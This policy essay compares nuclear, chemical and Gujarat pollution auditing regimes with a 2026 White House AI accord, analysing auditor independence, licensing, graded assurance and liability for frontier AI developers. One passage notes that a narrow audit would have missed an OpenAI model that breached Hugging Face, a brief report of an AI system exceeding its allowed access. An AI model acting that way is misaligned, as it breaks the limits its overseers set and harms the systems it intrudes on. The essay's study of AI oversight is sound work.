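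Nuclear operators have strong reasons to care about safety at one another's plants. An accident at one could turn the public against all of them, and American law makes reactor operators share the cost of a large accident beyond what the plant's own insurance covers. If that remaining cost were $5 billion, split equally among 100 reactors, the share would be $50 million per reactor. An inspection that reduced the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth about $5 million to the owners of the other 99.

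Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that an entire industry often shares the harm when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the work to the others. Insurance gives each operator its own incentive to do that work, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's assessments when it sets premiums. The operator of a poorly run plant can therefore pay more long before an accident happens.

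The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the institute with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice chose to share its assessment of a member with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They draw on a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry was small and that regulation limited competition, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival.

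The evidence for the institute's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though the institute has the better reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Operators and regulators also learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, and they might have applied those lessons without the institute.

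Frontier AI, like the nuclear industry, has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no common fund would make one developer pay for another's disaster. A serious AI accident would probably damage every developer's reputation. Chemical makers also shared a reputation, but the need to protect it was not enough to make Responsible Care reduce pollution. King and Lenox suggest this is because a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without changing what its members do.

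### Surveillance and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

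So surveillance and threats can have opposite effects. A company that promises to reform because a regulator is about to punish it may only want to avoid the punishment, and is less likely to mean it than a company that volunteers without being threatened. But regulators probably threaten the companies they already distrust, so part of this pattern may reflect which companies are threatened rather than the effect of the threats.

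The finding about poor compliers is a problem for any voluntary scheme, because those companies most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, but they see some value in it because some companies do act on their commitments when monitored. The White House Accord of September 2026 fits only half of their favourable case. Although its signatories faced public alarm without an explicit threat of sanctions, the accord itself provides for no government surveillance.

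### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor adds surveillance only if it reports honestly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with Gujarat's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which takes readings on three visits. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

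The state had tried to prevent this. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and each team had to include qualified engineers and scientists. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while honest measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

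The researchers took 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half in a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
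4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

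| | Within the legal limit on repeat readings | Within the limit according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | About 56% | About 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | About 62% | About 67% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Under the old system, false figures often fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously good. For airborne particles, 73 percent of auditors' readings lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat readings.

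Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at one that had hired it. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest firms, and shows that the terms of the job changed what firms reported.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, readings at plants in the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants (a standard deviation is the usual spread of readings around the average). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

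The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, but did not necessarily reach the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which better audits helped it identify.

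The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every plant in the reformed system got that change at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor that still had to win customers would have reason to be lenient even if the readings were repeated. The regulator approved the reforms and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, so the results may not carry over to an agency that doesn't want accurate reports.

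### What the accord says about auditors

The White House Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks each signatory to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The accord therefore leaves the choice of auditor to the developer, as Gujarat did before the experiment.

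| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat's experiment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, by default |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, by default |
| Standard | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Whether controls work "as intended" |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges | Nobody named |
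| Who must receive the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the developer's board |

The standard an auditor applies may matter as much as the auditor's independence. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether a developer met its own targets. If the developer's target is a filter that blocks half of all requests for help with a pathogen, and the filter does that, the auditor has nothing to report. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fix this if the standards are demanding.

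Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Antitrust rules also limited how far the chemical association could punish its members. An AI version of the nuclear institute, in which rivals inspect one another and penalise laggards, might therefore need either permission from Congress or a regulator in charge.

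The auditor clause also does not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor with only a customer's access to the released model will learn little about unreleased versions or what agents did during training. Such an audit would have missed the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems the audit finds, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results, so customers and legislators may never learn what those problems were.

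In *Schellman CEO*, a November 2026 opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) called it a critical gap that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She gave the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of the risks and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

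Avani Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Established firms like hers could meet those requirements more easily than new ones, so she has an interest in their adoption. But the Gujarat results support her basic complaint. They also suggest that her remedies may not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors already had to hold qualifications and certificates. She does not propose that anyone other than the developer choose or pay the assessor.

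The administration has given the signatories until the end of December 2026 to hire an auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Once the auditors are named, their other business will be worth checking, because a firm that already sells security advice to a developer has more to lose from giving it a bad report. The length of the contract also matters, since an auditor that needs renewal every year has a recurring reason to please the client.

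### Licensed verifiers and the pull towards leniency

A government could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. The FRONTIER Act proposes such licensing for auditors of the largest developers. California took a step in this direction in October 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, and it gives honest ones a reason to resist pressure, because they could lose a valuable licence.

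Licensed verifiers may still compete on leniency, as certifiers do in Lerner and Tirole's model. Duflo and colleagues describe the same incentive in Gujarat, where an audit firm gained business from a reputation for going easy on plants. The firms were all in effect licensed, but the threat of losing their licences did not stop false reports, probably because the regulator seldom checked. Developers would likewise hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

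Verifiers of frontier AI could have a stronger incentive to be lenient. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so it might lose only a fifteenth of its work if one customer left. A verifier that served two of the five leading developers could lose half of its frontier business if it failed one of them in an audit. But a regulator can watch three verifiers much more closely than the 42 audit firms that worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment.

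The obvious reform is to copy the Gujarat experiment by having developers pay a levy into a fund, a public body assign the verifiers, and a second team repeat some of the tests. The first two parts look feasible if there are enough qualified verifiers with no ties to the developer. Repeating tests is harder, because the engineers in Gujarat measured the same physical quantities with the same equipment as the auditors, and AI evaluators have few measures that settled. If 20 of 100 novices succeeded at a simulated weapons task in the verifier's trial and 28 of 100 did in the repeat, chance could easily explain the difference, so it would not justify cutting the verifier's pay. The second team could instead check whether the verifier ran the tests it claimed to have run, which would at least catch fabrication of the kind found in Gujarat.

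A government could also carry out assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The paper argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. The proposal would also require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but they could release them anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The institute points out that the strength of this requirement depends on the centre's capacity to keep up.

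Public assessors don't need to please a customer, but they can still be lenient for other reasons. SEC staff, for example, knew about risks at Bear Stearns and let the firm keep them. Combining private verifiers and government staff may be safer than relying on either alone, with the verifiers doing most of the testing and the government staff repeating a sample of the tests.

### Grading how closely an auditor looked

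Graded assurance would address Desai's complaint that two very different audits can satisfy the same promise. Each report would carry a level that tells readers how much the auditor saw. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme did something similar when it separated self-assessment from outside and government assessment. For AI, a simple scale might run as follows:

- Level 1: the auditor reads the developer's documents and interviews its staff.
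- Level 2: the auditor also tests the released model.
- Level 3: the auditor also tests unreleased versions without safeguards, and examines internal records.
- Level 4: the auditor has continuing access and repeats the tests as the model changes.

A customer could then tell whether an audit involved a week of interviews or a year of testing. Some assurance firms are already moving towards repeated tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification body, that combines a SOC 2 report with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

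An audit's level would show how closely the auditor looked, not how safe the model is. A Level 4 audit might find serious dangers that a Level 1 audit of the same model would miss, so a customer who treated the level as a safety score could prefer the wrong developer. Developers would also tend to buy the lowest level their customers accept, so the scale would do more good if a law or a large buyer required the upper levels for the most capable models.

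### After a bad report

An honest audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Gujarat plants expected their regulator to act, and those facing the harshest penalties made most of the pollution cuts. Under the accord, a developer that received a damning report would answer to its own board. State attorneys general could fine the developer for breaking its published framework, but the accord does not require it to show them the report.

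The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, as the backstop for the other duties. Audit reports would strengthen liability, because victims could use them to show that a developer had known about a danger. But this also makes audit reports, like detailed safety documents, risky for developers to have, which gives developers a reason to keep audits narrow. A legislature that relied on liability would therefore also need to specify what the audit covers and who must receive the full report.

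A disaster could also cost more than the developer is worth, and beyond that point greater liability adds no deterrence. A power to halt a model does not have this limit. The nuclear industry partly addresses the problem by spreading the cost of a large accident across all operators, which gives each a reason to inspect the others. AI developers could set up a similar fund, but they would have to agree on what counts as an accident and how much each should pay, and the most careful developers would have good reason to object to insuring the rest.
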